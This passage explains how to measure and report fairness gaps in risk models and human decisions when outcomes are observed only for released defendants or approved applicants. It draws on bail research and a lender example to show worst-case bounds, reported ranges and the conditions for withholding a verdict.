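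The researchers also calculated the gap naively, using only released defendants. This understated it by 1.2 points, a difference of borderline statistical significance, so selection bias was small in this case. That is reassuring about New York's bail data, where nearly three-quarters of outcomes are known, but it doesn't show that the bias would be small for a lender that approves one applicant in five.

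Arnold and colleagues found something similar in their 2024 follow-up, which examined risk scores instead of release recommendations. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting the model for selection reduced its squared error by about 12% but barely changed the racial gap. The method also works for human decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used it to attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions.

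The weak point is extrapolation. Some judges release 85% of defendants or more, so the curve has to be extended only a little, but the people whom even those judges detain may be much riskier than it implies. An evaluator who distrusts the extrapolation can use the most lenient judges to calculate worst-case bounds. If they release 85% of defendants and 32% of those released commit misconduct, then μ is between 27% and 42%, depending on how many of the remaining 15% would have committed misconduct if released. Rambachan and colleagues use random assignment in this way to obtain bounds. At a bank whose most generous loan officer approves half of all applicants, the same calculation would leave half of the outcomes unknown, and extrapolating a curve would be mostly guesswork.

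The design also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. It would fail if lenient judges also set easier release conditions that changed how defendants behaved. It also needs many cases per decision-maker, so most small employers can't use it. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require treating anyone differently.

### Reporting a range, and when to withhold a verdict

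An evaluator who reports a range should state the population, the metric, the assumption behind each range and the point at which the conclusion would change. For the lender, a report could say:

> Among the 2,000 men and women who applied last year, the model's true positive rate was 11 points lower for women if outcomes are missing at random. It was 2 to 19 points lower if applicants with unknown outcomes repay at rates within 10 points of similar applicants with known outcomes. If those repayment rates could differ by more than about 13 points, we cannot tell from the data which group has the lower true positive rate. With no assumption about the unknown outcomes, the rate for women could be anywhere from 51 points lower than the rate for men to 32 points higher.

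These figures describe only last year's applicants. If the claim covers future applicants too, the evaluator should extend both ends of each range to allow for chance. More records of the same kind would shrink only that allowance. The evaluator shouldn't present the middle of a range as a best estimate.

To reach a verdict, the evaluator also needs a tolerance, chosen before anyone sees the results. Suppose the lender and its regulator agree to accept a gap of up to 5 points in either direction. If the whole range lies within 5 points of zero, the evaluator can say that the model meets the standard. If the whole range lies beyond 5 points on one side, the model fails. The 10-point assumption gives a range from 2 to 19 points, which crosses the 5-point limit. The evaluator can say that women do worse under that assumption, but should not say whether the model passes.

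The evaluator should also decline to give a verdict if it depends on an assumption that nobody can support with evidence from outside the data, if two defensible assumptions lead to opposite verdicts, or if the lender has never approved a certain kind of applicant and there are enough of them to change the answer. The evaluator can still report the approval rates, which are certain, and may be able to show that another rule is better whatever the missing outcomes are. The report can also say which outcomes would settle the verdict and roughly how many loans it would take to collect them.

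An institution might welcome this uncertainty, since a model that nobody can show to be unfair may stay in use for years. A regulator could leave it to the lender to supply better evidence, as in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, by allowing continued use of the model only if the lender runs a small random trial or follows up refused applicants. That seems fair where the lender can collect the outcomes safely and at modest cost, but much less fair where the only way to learn them is to expose people to serious harm.
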